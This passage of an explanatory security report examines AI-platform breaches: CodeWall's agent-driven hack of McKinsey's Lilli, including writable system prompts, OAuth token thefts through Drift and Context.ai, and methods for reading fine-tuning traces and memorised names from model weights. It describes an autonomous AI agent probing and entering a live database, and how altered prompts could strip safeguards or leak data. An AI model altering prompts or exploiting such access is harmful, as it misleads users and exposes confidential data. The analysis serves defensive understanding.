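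CodeWall claims that the text of the research passages itself was readable. McKinsey has said elsewhere that the library holds over 200,000 documents. That would be about 18 passages per document, so the 3.68 million passages could well be the whole collection.

This material is less sensitive for clients than the chats. McKinsey employs "data stewards" who remove confidential client details before documents enter the library, and the Hacker News commenter described the contents as "highly sanitized", with no client names or real numbers. But the passages still show how McKinsey reviews a factory or plans a merger, so they were probably the most valuable part of the database for anyone copying the firm's procedures.

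CodeWall gives only a count of the custom assistants and doesn't say whether the agent could read their instructions. The count itself is hard to interpret. It comes to almost seven assistants for each of the 57,000 user accounts, while McKinsey's chief executive has spoken of 25,000 AI agents, so the larger number may include private experiments and abandoned drafts. (McKinsey has about 40,000 staff, so the accounts probably include former employees too.)

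If the instructions were readable, they would have been useful in the same way as those Tomasz wrote for Brellow's repairers. One of McKinsey's early agents, Tone of Voice, rewrites rough drafts to the standard the firm expects in documents for partners or clients, so its instructions might amount to a style guide. A rival would learn from the assistants' names alone which tasks McKinsey's consultants had handed over to AI.

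The 95 configurations would show how McKinsey told Lilli to answer, cite its sources and refuse requests, and which models it used. They include models McKinsey had fine-tuned. According to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, the team trained five small models of its own to interpret questions and make answers more relevant.

Some of this was never very secret. McKinsey offers clients a version of Lilli's architecture, and in early 2025 its technology chief described Lilli's retrieval process to The Stack and named the outside models it used. She didn't give details of the firm's own filter, which checks whether a passage is relevant enough to use. A competitor building a similar assistant would probably learn more from that filter and the exact wording of the prompts than from the list of models.

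CodeWall also counted 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages passing through outside AI providers. It says these showed how documents moved through the system, but doesn't make clear whether their contents were readable.

### Prompts that an outsider could rewrite

The flaw let intruders change the database as well as read it, and CodeWall says the database also held Lilli's system prompts. They could therefore have altered the instructions behind every answer without changing Lilli's code.

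Suppose an intruder changed one figure in Brellow's system prompt, raising the amount service staff can refund without approval from €300 to €3,000. Priya relies on the assistant for the limit, so she would follow the new one. Brellow might not notice until someone added up the month's refunds.

Consultants' advice is harder to check than a refund. CodeWall's examples include slightly altered financial models and recommendations, which consultants would trust because they came from the firm's own tool. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), by Jon Iwry of the school's Accountable AI Lab, treats this as a threat to the soundness of corporate decisions and compares it to tampering with a supplier. A changed system prompt could affect everyone who used Lilli, whereas the document that Håkon Måløy used against Copilot affected only the reports that drew on it.

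CodeWall points out that a rewritten prompt could be used to make Lilli include confidential information in ordinary answers, which consultants might then paste into client documents. It could also remove the safeguards that stop Lilli from disclosing internal data.

Lilli cites its source documents, so a careful consultant could check its answers against them. This gives some protection against an invented figure, but less against an answer that leaves out an inconvenient study. The prompts also control how Lilli cites its sources.

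CodeWall claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian (2026), a security analyst who had no part in the test, calls this too absolute in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*. Databases can record every change, and a company can keep old versions of its prompts and compare them. Whether McKinsey did either is not public.

CodeWall says it had write access to Lilli's prompts but doesn't report changing any, so the danger is inferred from that access, not demonstrated. Some accounts, including Wharton's, refer to 95 writable prompts, but CodeWall's own figure is for configurations, and it doesn't say how many prompts they contained.

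### What the agent read

In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) said it had fixed the flaw "within hours". It also said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

McKinsey's statement doesn't contradict CodeWall's main claim, because it concerns what someone actually accessed, while CodeWall lists what an outsider could have reached. Kiledjian makes the same distinction and criticises CodeWall for blurring what could be reached, what was accessed and what was copied out. He notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and that its figures could be records the agent retrieved or only totals.

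These figures were almost certainly totals of what was stored, rather than of what the agent read. Reading 46.5 million messages in two hours would have meant about 6,500 a second, through a route that at first yielded one error message at a time, whereas counting them takes a single command. CodeWall also says that it accessed only as much as it needed to confirm each flaw, and it told the Financial Times that the agent stopped trying to access files once it had found the problems.

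The agent did access some live data, though. CodeWall mentions a real employee's identifier and says the agent read employees' search histories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* therefore treats the case as an actual incident and not just a vulnerability. That seems right, although the entry lists only CodeWall's own report and adds no independent evidence.

McKinsey's statement covers client information but not the firm's research, prompts or employee accounts, so it could be true even if McKinsey lost its own methods. It also doesn't cover whether anyone had altered a prompt.

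The investigation also had little time, since McKinsey was already giving reporters the same conclusion on 9 March, a week after it closed the entry points. Kiledjian doubts that a week is long enough to establish that nobody else had used the flaw before. How much the lack of evidence means depends on whether Lilli kept complete logs for the whole period, but McKinsey has published neither the report nor the name of the forensics firm.

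CodeWall also warrants caution. Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. On Hacker News, a commenter who identified himself as the founder said that a language model had written most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. The hack was also good advertising. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* reported that the company formally launched in October 2026 and cited the McKinsey case as a demonstration of the product.

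McKinsey confirmed a flaw and hasn't publicly disputed CodeWall's figures. Price says that McKinsey's staff read and amended the post before it was published, but doesn't say what they changed. The evidence that outsiders could reach the chats and prompts is therefore fairly good, but there is no public evidence that anyone took them.

### Who chose the target

CodeWall wrote that its agent had suggested McKinsey as a target by itself and that such choices would become "the new normal". But Price told The Stack that he had asked a model to find prominent organisations that publish rules for reporting security flaws and meet a few other criteria. When CodeWall later tested Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a rival of McKinsey, the agent again proposed the target and CodeWall agreed. In both cases a person set the terms and approved the attack.

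The argument over permission is more serious. Price regards McKinsey's published rules as explicit authorisation to test. Kiledjian replies that a policy on reporting flaws doesn't give everyone the right to explore a live database, and that nobody has confirmed that the rules covered Lilli. McKinsey hasn't publicly objected.

### An ordinary flaw with wider consequences

Kiledjian calls the case a conventional security failure on a system that happens to run AI. Open documentation, missing logins and SQL injection could have exposed a hotel's booking system in the same way, and nobody had to trick Lilli's model. CodeWall's next case, described in *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, supports him because the mistake was equally basic: an entry point without a login accepted database commands directly. That database held mostly employment and other commercial data, not an assistant's chats.

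D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, agrees about the cause but argues that the assistant increased the damage. If one system holds the prompts, retrieval settings and users' histories, an intruder can change the assistant's behaviour as well as read its records. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* also treats the consequences as the new part, because an old kind of flaw could have altered the answers that thousands of people received.

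CodeWall's account leaves some doubt about how much was stored in one place. According to CodeWall, the chats and prompts shared a database, but its account lists the research passages under the heading "Beyond the Database". The files may have been elsewhere too. If so, storing them separately would have limited the loss to their names and links, which supports D'Angelo's argument.

A login on 22 entry points would have prevented the attack, and McKinsey could have added one without special knowledge of AI. But the firm's testers had missed the flaw for a long time, and any large company will miss some flaws. The damage then depends on what the faulty component can reach. The component that saved searches had far more access than it needed, because it could read consultants' chats and even rewrite the system prompts.

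It also made employees' individual permissions irrelevant. A stranger who hijacked Priya's Copilot session could reach only what she could open. But Lilli's database returned data to its own software without checking which employee a request was for, so an outsider with no account could reach every consultant's chats at once.

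## Stolen access tokens: Salesloft Drift and Context.ai

CodeWall's agent got into Lilli through entry points that did not require a login. A thief can also get past a login with a stolen access token, like the one Priya's assistant uses to open Brellow's order system. In August 2025, a thief used stolen tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy customer records from many companies. In spring 2026, someone used a token from Context.ai, which makes AI tools for office work, to get into Vercel, a company that hosts other companies' websites. In both cases the thief stole the assistant's access, not its model, and did not have to ask the assistant anything, so filtering its conversations would not have helped.

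### What an employee hands over

Suppose Lena works in Brellow's marketing team, which keeps its files in Google Workspace, Google's package of mail, calendar and document services. She signs up for an outside AI tool that builds presentations, then connects it to her work account.

According to Google, the tool's website sends Lena's browser to Google, where she signs in and gives a second proof of identity if Brellow requires one. The tool receives neither her password nor the second proof. Google then shows her a consent screen listing the permissions the tool has asked for. Each permission corresponds to a scope, which limits what data the token opens and what its holder can do with that data. A token for Lena's calendar, for example, doesn't open her contacts.

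One scope covers only the files that Lena picks, while another covers everything she can open in Google Drive. Google advises developers to ask for each permission only when the tool needs it, but a tool can ask for everything at the start, and an employee in a hurry will probably agree.

The tool then receives two tokens. The access token gives the tool access to Lena's data but usually expires after an hour. The refresh token lets the tool get new access tokens without asking her again, so the vendor stores it. This allows the tool to update her slides overnight, but the refresh token may still be on the vendor's servers long after she has stopped using the tool.

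A thief who copies the tokens doesn't need Lena's password or her phone for the second login step. Google's servers check only whether a token is valid and covers the requested data, and Lena completed the second step before she gave her consent. To renew the access, the thief may also need the secret that identifies the tool to Google, but the vendor has to store that too.

According to *The Vercel Breach* (2026), an analysis by the security firm Trend Micro, such tokens survive a password change, but this is true of many tokens, not all. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that Google cancels tokens with access to a user's mail when the password changes. A token that covers only Drive would keep working. Lena would have little reason to change her password anyway, since nobody has stolen it.

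The vendor keeps a token for every user who has connected an account, so one break-in can give a thief access to hundreds of companies.

### Drift: customer records from hundreds of companies

Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass enquiries to staff. The sales software firm Salesloft bought it in 2024. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, a service for keeping records of customers, sales and complaints, and Drift stored the tokens for these connections.

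Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, traced the theft to an intruder who had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025, according to the news site The Record. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's and Drift's systems, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud systems and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

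*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how the thief used the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief counted and exported records from many companies' Salesforce systems, including customer accounts, sales under negotiation, the companies' own users, and support cases. The thief then searched the copies for passwords and digital keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google judged that finding these credentials was the thief's main aim.

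On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens. At the time, Salesloft believed the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Eight days later Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to get into the mail of a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

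Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, though it isn't clear from that figure how many lost data. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", which could also be true, since it has so many.

### What the thief learned about Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), which provides security and other services for websites, described its own loss in detail. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several hours on 14 August studying how its customer support works, including how staff handle different types of case and how cases are assigned and escalated. The thief also looked up how much data they could extract before reaching Salesforce's limits.

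On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs. It believes the thief had studied its system partly to avoid detection, so knowledge of the company's internal procedures helped the thief steal from it.

Cloudflare says that the thief accessed only data in support cases, but its timeline also includes other requests. One was for up to 5,000 entries from the history of who had worked on which case. Another was for the names, job titles, departments and phone numbers of the 20 users who had logged in most recently. Cloudflare's statement may refer only to the bulk export. If the smaller requests succeeded, the thief also learned a little about who does what at the company.

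Support cases are revealing because staff use them to talk to each other as well as to customers. If Brellow kept its cases in Salesforce, one might contain a retailer's complaint about dented ovens, Priya's question to her manager, and the reply that Brellow replaces ovens without inspection for anyone who buys 200 a year. An attacker would learn one exception to the rules from that case, and from ten thousand cases would learn which complaints Brellow usually pays for and which it rejects. The sales records could show which retailers Brellow was negotiating with and what prices it had offered them.

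Zscaler, a security company, lost this kind of material through Drift. According to SiliconANGLE, the thief accessed business contacts and their job titles, licensing and commercial information, and the text of support cases.

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or digital keys in support cases, but some include them when they need help. It found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen text, saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all. On 9 August, three days before the thief first logged in, someone using the same internet address tried a token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer, but it didn't work. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests that the thief may have found it in another Drift customer's records.

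The evidence of theft is stronger here than for any of the Copilot flaws, because Cloudflare has confirmed that a thief took its data. The thief's search for credentials suggests a motive other than learning how these companies work. But the thief still has the text, and could read it for another purpose or sell it to someone who would.

### Context.ai: from one employee's consent to customers' passwords

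In June 2025 Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, in which AI agents help individual users make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in other applications, such as their Google accounts.

The security firm Hudson Rock reported that malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee searched for cheats for the game Roblox. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that the malware collected Google Workspace logins and keys to several other services. The break-in may have started with this infection. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, but Help Net Security noted that Context.ai had not explained how the intruder got in.

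Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), dated 19 April, reports that the company found an intruder in its Amazon cloud systems in March. The company hired the forensics firm CrowdStrike, told one customer, and shut down the systems behind the Office Suite. It learned only in April, after Vercel contacted it, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

The attacker used one of these tokens to gain access to Vercel. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one employee had signed up for the Office Suite with a Vercel work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over this employee's Google account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and from there reached some of Vercel's internal systems.

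Vercel hasn't explained exactly how the attacker got from the Google account into its own systems. Trend Micro suggests that the Google login may have given access to other company systems, or that the attacker found passwords in the employee's mail or files. The second possibility would matter for any company with old passwords in its documents, because an attacker with a token that can only read files could use those passwords to get into other systems.

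Inside Vercel, the attacker reached customers' environment variables, which are settings a website needs to run, such as a database's address and password. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could read its value back. According to Vercel's *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, the company's systems could decrypt such values only while building a customer's site. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

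Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all these variables in storage. A table in Trend Micro's analysis implies that it does not, although the same analysis quotes Rauch correctly. Encryption in storage mainly protects against disk theft, so it did not stop an attacker inside a system that decrypts ordinary variables for its users.

If Vercel had hosted Brellow's online shop and the password to the order database had been saved as an ordinary variable, the attacker could have read the password and perhaps used it to access the orders. Brellow would then have lost its customer records because an employee of another company had tried a presentation tool that nobody at Brellow had heard of.

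Vercel first reported that the attacker had compromised the variables of a "limited subset" of customers. It later found a small number of additional accounts but gave no total. One customer said that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel announced the breach, OpenAI had warned him about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. Trend Micro points out that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the theft by then. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

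Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered Vercel's source code, databases and access keys for sale and demanded a $2 million ransom. The group denied involvement. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst who also worked on the Drift case, thought the seller was probably an imposter, according to ITPro's *Everything we know about the Vercel data breach so far*.

It is unclear how much the attacker learned about Vercel's work. The "Allow All" permissions may have given the attacker access to the employee's mail and documents, but Vercel hasn't reported whether the attacker read them. Vercel said that the attacker had an in-depth understanding of its product's programming interfaces, and Rauch suspected that the attacker had used AI to work faster. Neither would have required stolen documents, since developers outside Vercel use those interfaces every day.

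### Whose configuration allowed it?

In its statement, Context.ai puts some of the responsibility on Vercel, whose settings "appear to have allowed" an employee to grant such broad permissions in its Google Workspace. In its bulletin, Vercel traces the incident to Context.ai, whose compromised app may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. The bulletin doesn't mention Vercel's Workspace settings, and most of its advice is for customers, such as replacing their passwords and using the "sensitive" option.

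Context.ai is probably right about the setting. Google lets employees connect any outside app to their work accounts by default, so Vercel may never have changed it. Vercel had more reason than most companies to change it, because other firms trusted it with their passwords.

But this doesn't excuse Context.ai, which stored the token and lost it. It didn't notice the loss for about a month, and its statement doesn't explain why a tool for making presentations needed such wide permissions. Vercel's best defence is that it couldn't have cancelled a token it didn't know was stolen, but this doesn't cover the design of its environment variables, which it controlled and which had nothing to do with Context.ai. A narrower permission might have kept the thief out of Vercel, and stricter protection for variables would have left far fewer readable passwords to find there.

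### Who may connect an app

A company can require an administrator to approve each outside app before employees connect it. The main services now have different defaults.

| Service | Who can connect an outside app by default | Apps that employees connected earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Any employee, with any app | Keep their access until someone cancels it |
| Microsoft 365 | Only an administrator, if the app wants to read files, mail, chats or calendars | Keep their access |
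| Salesforce | Most users can connect only apps that the company has installed | Mostly keep their access |

Microsoft introduced its rule for files and sites between July and August 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). It extended the rule to mail, chats and calendars in November, and to more types of access, such as contacts and tasks, in mid-2026, according to Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* (2026). Companies that had set their own rules kept them, and popular mail programs are exempt. Salesforce's restriction dates from September 2025, according to its *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025).

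A review might well have stopped the Context.ai connection, because an administrator at Vercel would have had to approve wide access for a consumer product. It would have done much less to prevent the Drift theft, because companies like Cloudflare had chosen Drift as a business tool and their administrators would presumably have approved it.

Reviews also take time, and an administrator who receives thirty requests a week may start approving them without looking. If Brellow blocked everything, Lena might copy her files to a private account and connect the tool there, where Brellow could not see or cancel the connection.

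### How much an app may do

The scope of access mattered in both cases. A website chatbot needs to save a visitor's name and question, and perhaps look up whether the visitor is already a customer. At Cloudflare, the stolen Drift credential could also be used to list every type of record in the system and export the text of the support cases. Cloudflare now recommends giving each outside app only the access it needs and never letting a vendor use an administrator's account.

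It also recommends accepting an app's token only from known internet addresses. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from rented servers at Amazon and DigitalOcean, so accepting the token only from Drift's own servers would probably have kept the thief out.

Google Workspace administrators can limit an app to particular scopes or block scopes that Google classes as high-risk, such as reading all of a user's mail or Drive files. A tool that could open only the files Lena picked would do most of what she wanted, but she would have to choose the files for each presentation. An agent meant to find the right material by itself could not work this way.

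### Protection that customers had to switch on

Vercel's "sensitive" option was off by default, and Trend Micro argues that few customers will use a safeguard they must switch on for each password. This seems right, because developers in a hurry tend to move on once the site works.

Vercel later changed its command-line tool to make new variables for live sites and previews sensitive by default, according to NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*. It then replaced the sensitive setting with two types of variable, according to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. Colleagues with access can still read the value of a Config variable, but nobody can read back the value of a Secret.

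At the same time, Vercel retired an optional policy that let a team make every new variable for live sites and previews sensitive. The reason, according to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, is that developers can now choose the right type for each variable instead of treating everything as a secret. That is more convenient for harmless settings, which people often need to check. But it leaves the decision about each password to the person entering it, although the form now prompts them to choose.

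### Tokens that nobody cancels

A company can prevent further use of a stolen token by cancelling it, which it can't do with a copied model. But someone first has to know that the token exists and that a thief has it.

Five days passed between the thief's first login and the export, but Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens only on 20 August, three days after the export, and Cloudflare didn't hear about the problem until 23 August. After the theft, Cloudflare replaced the keys for all its outside services and began renewing them weekly, so that a stolen key would soon stop working.

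Context.ai shut down its Amazon systems in March, but this didn't cancel the tokens, because Google's servers accept or reject them. If Context.ai had asked Google to cancel all the tokens that month, the thief might have lost access to the employee's account. But Trend Micro dates the first use of the employee's token to March too, so the thief may already have moved on to Vercel's systems by then.

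Stricter rules for new apps don't solve this problem. Microsoft says that a change to its consent settings affects only future requests, not permissions already granted. Google Workspace administrators can go further by restricting a service such as Drive, which cancels the tokens of every app they haven't approved for it. Some employees will then lose a tool they use every day and have to ask for it back.

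The administrators can also see which apps have accessed the company's data and how many people use each one. At Brellow, that list might include a presentation tool whose only user, Lena, tried it once two years ago and has forgotten that it can still read her files.

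## What a fine-tuned model's weights reveal about its training

Brellow can cancel the tokens Lena handed out, but it can't disable a stolen copy of the model it fine-tuned on four thousand old replies to customers. If that model has 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the file is about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Besides questioning the model in private, the thief can inspect the numbers it computes while processing a text, which Priya can't do from a chat window.

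Thieves can often get the base model as well, because many companies start from one that anyone can download. Cursor, which makes an AI program for writing code, launched its Composer 2 model in 2026 without naming the base model. Within hours, a developer found an internal name in the data that Cursor's service sent back, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The name pointed to Kimi K2.5, a public model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed that it was the base. Someone with the weights would probably have identified the base model even faster, since few public models have the same number and size of layers.

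Any difference between the stolen model and the public base model comes from Brellow's own training, so a thief who has both can look in those differences for traces of the four thousand letters.

### Which models thieves have taken

According to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, the research organisation RAND has listed 38 ways to reach and copy a model's weights or training data, such as using stolen credentials. Far fewer thefts of a company's fine-tuned model have been confirmed, and "model theft" often means something else. For example, OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers firms that, according to Anthropic, copied Claude's abilities by querying it through large numbers of accounts. It also covers Anthropic's accidental leak of 500,000 lines of source code for the program Claude Code, not the model itself.

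The break-ins at Fireworks come closest. In July 2026, three months before the break-ins, Fireworks (2026) announced that it enabled companies like Uber and Shopify to train custom models, which it promoted as a way to "better reflect the knowledge, workflows, and customer context unique to their businesses". Some of the models on its servers may therefore have learned a company's procedures.

The breaches exposed unfinished model weights and parts of datasets from a small number of customers, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Fireworks had no evidence that customers' prompts or the models' answers had leaked. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* reports that the attackers compromised certain customers' model weights, but doesn't describe the weights as unfinished. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands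 of drivers* quotes Fireworks' phrase, "incomplete models". If Fireworks meant models saved partway through training, a thief could probably still run them, and they would already have learned something from the data.

Fireworks hasn't said whose models these were or what data they were trained on. So there is no publicly confirmed theft of a model trained on a company's internal documents, though this may have been such a theft.

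At least 14 platforms for building AI applications reported security incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The security firm Wiz traced two stolen keys and found that someone had tested each one 30 minutes after getting it. The thieves probably wanted tokens for LLMJacking rather than the information in the models.

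Thieves may also get a model's training data, which is far easier to read than its weights. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, thieves took a key from Fireworks that opened a storage area where Cursor shared data with the company. They copied records of customers' sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025. The records came from users who had not switched on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use them for training. Some contained readable digital keys, which the thieves used to get into other Cursor systems. Cursor says the records involved fewer than 0.05% of its users.

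Security researchers have gained access to larger numbers of private models. In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, which store or run AI models for other companies. They broke through the barriers between customers and say they accessed millions of confidential items, including models, datasets and code, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). All three services worked with Wiz to fix the flaws. Wiz later found access tokens that a company had left in a deleted copy of a code project. The tokens opened about a thousand private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, which doesn't mention anyone copying them.

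### Subtracting one model from the other

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested how much comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model reveals. They wanted to know whether the small fine-tuned models used in safety experiments are realistic, not to study stolen company models. But a thief could use the same method, since it needs only the two models and some ordinary text.

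A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), called the token's activations. The researchers gave the base model and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 texts, taken from general training data with no connection to the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each of the five positions they then calculated

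d = average over all texts of (h_tuned − h_base)

where h_tuned and h_base are the activations of the same token in the two models.

This example uses invented numbers and three activations per token, whereas real models have a thousand or more. Brellow's fine-tuned model and its base model each process the first token of three texts.

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
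| Football report | 2.0, 5.0, 1.0 | 2.1, 4.8, 4.0 | +0.1, −0.2, +3.0 |
| Poem about snow | 7.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 6.8, 1.1, 6.1 | −0.2, +0.1, +3.1 |
| Train timetable | 4.0, 3.0, 0.0 | 4.1, 3.1, 2.9 | +0.1, +0.1, +2.9 |
| Average | | | 0.0, 0.0, +3.0 |

The first two differences cancel out, but the third remains because the fine-tuned model computes a higher third number whatever the text. If that number is usually high in texts about refunds, the fine-tuned model processes a train timetable a little as though it were a refund letter. The difference appears even in unrelated texts, so the thief can find it without first guessing that Brellow's training involved refunds.

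The next step turns the difference, d, into words. The method that worked better, called Patchscope, uses a prompt that repeats a pattern (a word, an arrow, the same word) and ends with a question mark. The researchers replaced the activations of the last token with a scaled copy of d, and the model continued the pattern with the word that best matched the new activations.

Finally, the researchers added the difference back to the fine-tuned model while it answered 20 everyday requests, which is called steering:

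h_new = h_tuned + s × d

Here s sets the strength of the steering, and the researchers chose the largest value at which the answers still made sense. With the invented numbers and s = 2, steering would change a token's activations from 5, 2 and 4 to 5, 2 and 10. Steering therefore exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.

One model was trained on artificial scientific documents full of false facts about baking cakes. Patchscope produced words such as "culinary" for this model. When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began what looked like a manual on baking methods. A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by praising high-growth stocks. Another model was trained only on lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats, and it picked up that preference. The words it produced included "cat"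 and "kitty".

### How much an investigator could work out

Minder and colleagues applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, which they or other researchers had built from 7 existing models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty of the fine-tuned models had learned false facts, six had learned bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. At the most revealing of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training.

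To test whether these clues were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the training. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. For comparison, a second agent received no clues but could question the models up to 50 times. Another language model, which was given the right answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. For most kinds of model, a grade of 2 meant that the description identified the general subject, and higher grades required details.

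| Investigator | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Clues and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Clues and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No clues and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

With the clues, the investigator did more than twice as well on the general subject and 30 times as well on the details. The second ratio overstates the improvement, which was from 1% to 30%. Even with the clues, the investigator missed many of the details for most of the models.

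What counted as a detail also varied by model. For the models trained on false facts about cakes, the investigator had to find particular claims, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees. For the cat-loving model, it only had to name the animal. The cake models are the best guide for a company, since "bake at 450 degrees" is much like "refund up to €300". The investigator without clues did well only on the models with a secret word, which talked openly about their game.

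Language models did both the investigating and the grading, which could have skewed the results. When the researchers repeated the test with other graders and with a Google model as the investigator, the clues helped just as clearly.

The thief doesn't need the exact model the company started from, either. Developers usually train a raw text model to chat before releasing it, and companies then fine-tune the chat version. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the raw version instead, the investigator did about as well, even though the difference between the two models then included all the chat training. The researchers tested this on only five sets of false facts in two families of models.

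### Would it work on a company's model?

The test models were trained on much narrower data than most company models. In one experiment, each false-fact model was trained on 40,000 documents about a single topic, built around perhaps 5 to 15 key facts. The researchers think the models learned a shortcut. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by making cake-related words more likely, whatever the input.

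They tested this explanation by replacing each fine-tuned model's numbers with its base model's, but only along the direction of the difference. The models then did worse on the cake documents. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if their bias towards cakes had been interfering. The third had changed so much in training that almost any swap disrupted it.

Minder and colleagues tried the easy remedy this suggests, which is to mix unrelated web texts into the training documents. Adding 4,000 such texts to the 40,000 training documents made the traces much weaker, and when they added 40,000, no investigator got an average grade above 2. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the smallest one from Meta's Llama family. A company that used this method might get a safer model that knew less about its refund practice. The researchers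 also can't be sure the mixture removes every trace.

Fine-tuning for general chat left little or no visible trace. Some models adapted to a wider field, which is probably closer to what companies do, had weaker but still partly readable traces. Brellow's four thousand letters fall somewhere in between. All of them concern appliance complaints, which strengthens the trace, but there are only a tenth as many letters as cake documents, and the researchers found that using fewer documents weakens it. A model trained on files from every department would probably reveal less than one trained only for the service desk.

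Learning a model's general subject might not help a thief much. The intruders at Fireworks also accessed the names and descriptions of customers' resources, and a name like "Brellow returns assistant" would already reveal the subject. The method would be more useful if Brellow were training a model with an uninformative name on plans for an unannounced product.

The thief would also have trouble telling real details from invented ones. A steered model writes new text in the style of the training data, and the researchers measured how close it came by comparing meaning, not wording. So a stolen Brellow model might write a convincing refund letter with a limit of €250 when the real limit is €300, and nothing in the letter would show the error.

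### Text the model has memorised

A fine-tuned model can retain some of its training text word for word. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) looked for names that a model had seen in training but never had to write. Their largest set of real documents was 26,306 discharge summaries from a hospital in Munich. The fine-tuned models learned to write the plan for further treatment from a summary, a task for which patients' and doctors' names are irrelevant.

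The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the original record and checked whether it continued with that name. In a stronger version of the test they also supplied the name's first letter. They ran the same test on the models before fine-tuning. These are the results of the stronger version for five of the seven models, with the number of different names in brackets.

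| Model | Correct names before fine-tuning | Correct names after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The hospital's records are private, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen them before fine-tuning. The names in the middle column must be mostly lucky guesses, which are easier when the surname is common and its first letter is given. Only an increase after fine-tuning would suggest memorisation, and the two largest models got fewer names right afterwards. The smallest model got more right, but the extra correct answers repeated the same few names, since it produced 15 different ones both before and after. When the researchers repeated its training several times, it averaged about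 46 correct answers instead of 91, and the number varied widely between runs.

This is modest evidence that fine-tuned models memorise names. A looser test, which counted any name from the records and not just the right one, found more. Without being given a first letter, the Llama model with 3 billion weights produced 945 of these names before fine-tuning and 4,803 afterwards. A thief could use them to learn who appears in the records, but not to connect a person to an illness.

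How often a name appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of whether it would leak, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but they leaked only after much more aggressive training. The researchers suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. If they are right, Brellow can't assume that a rule is safe just because it appears in only a few letters.

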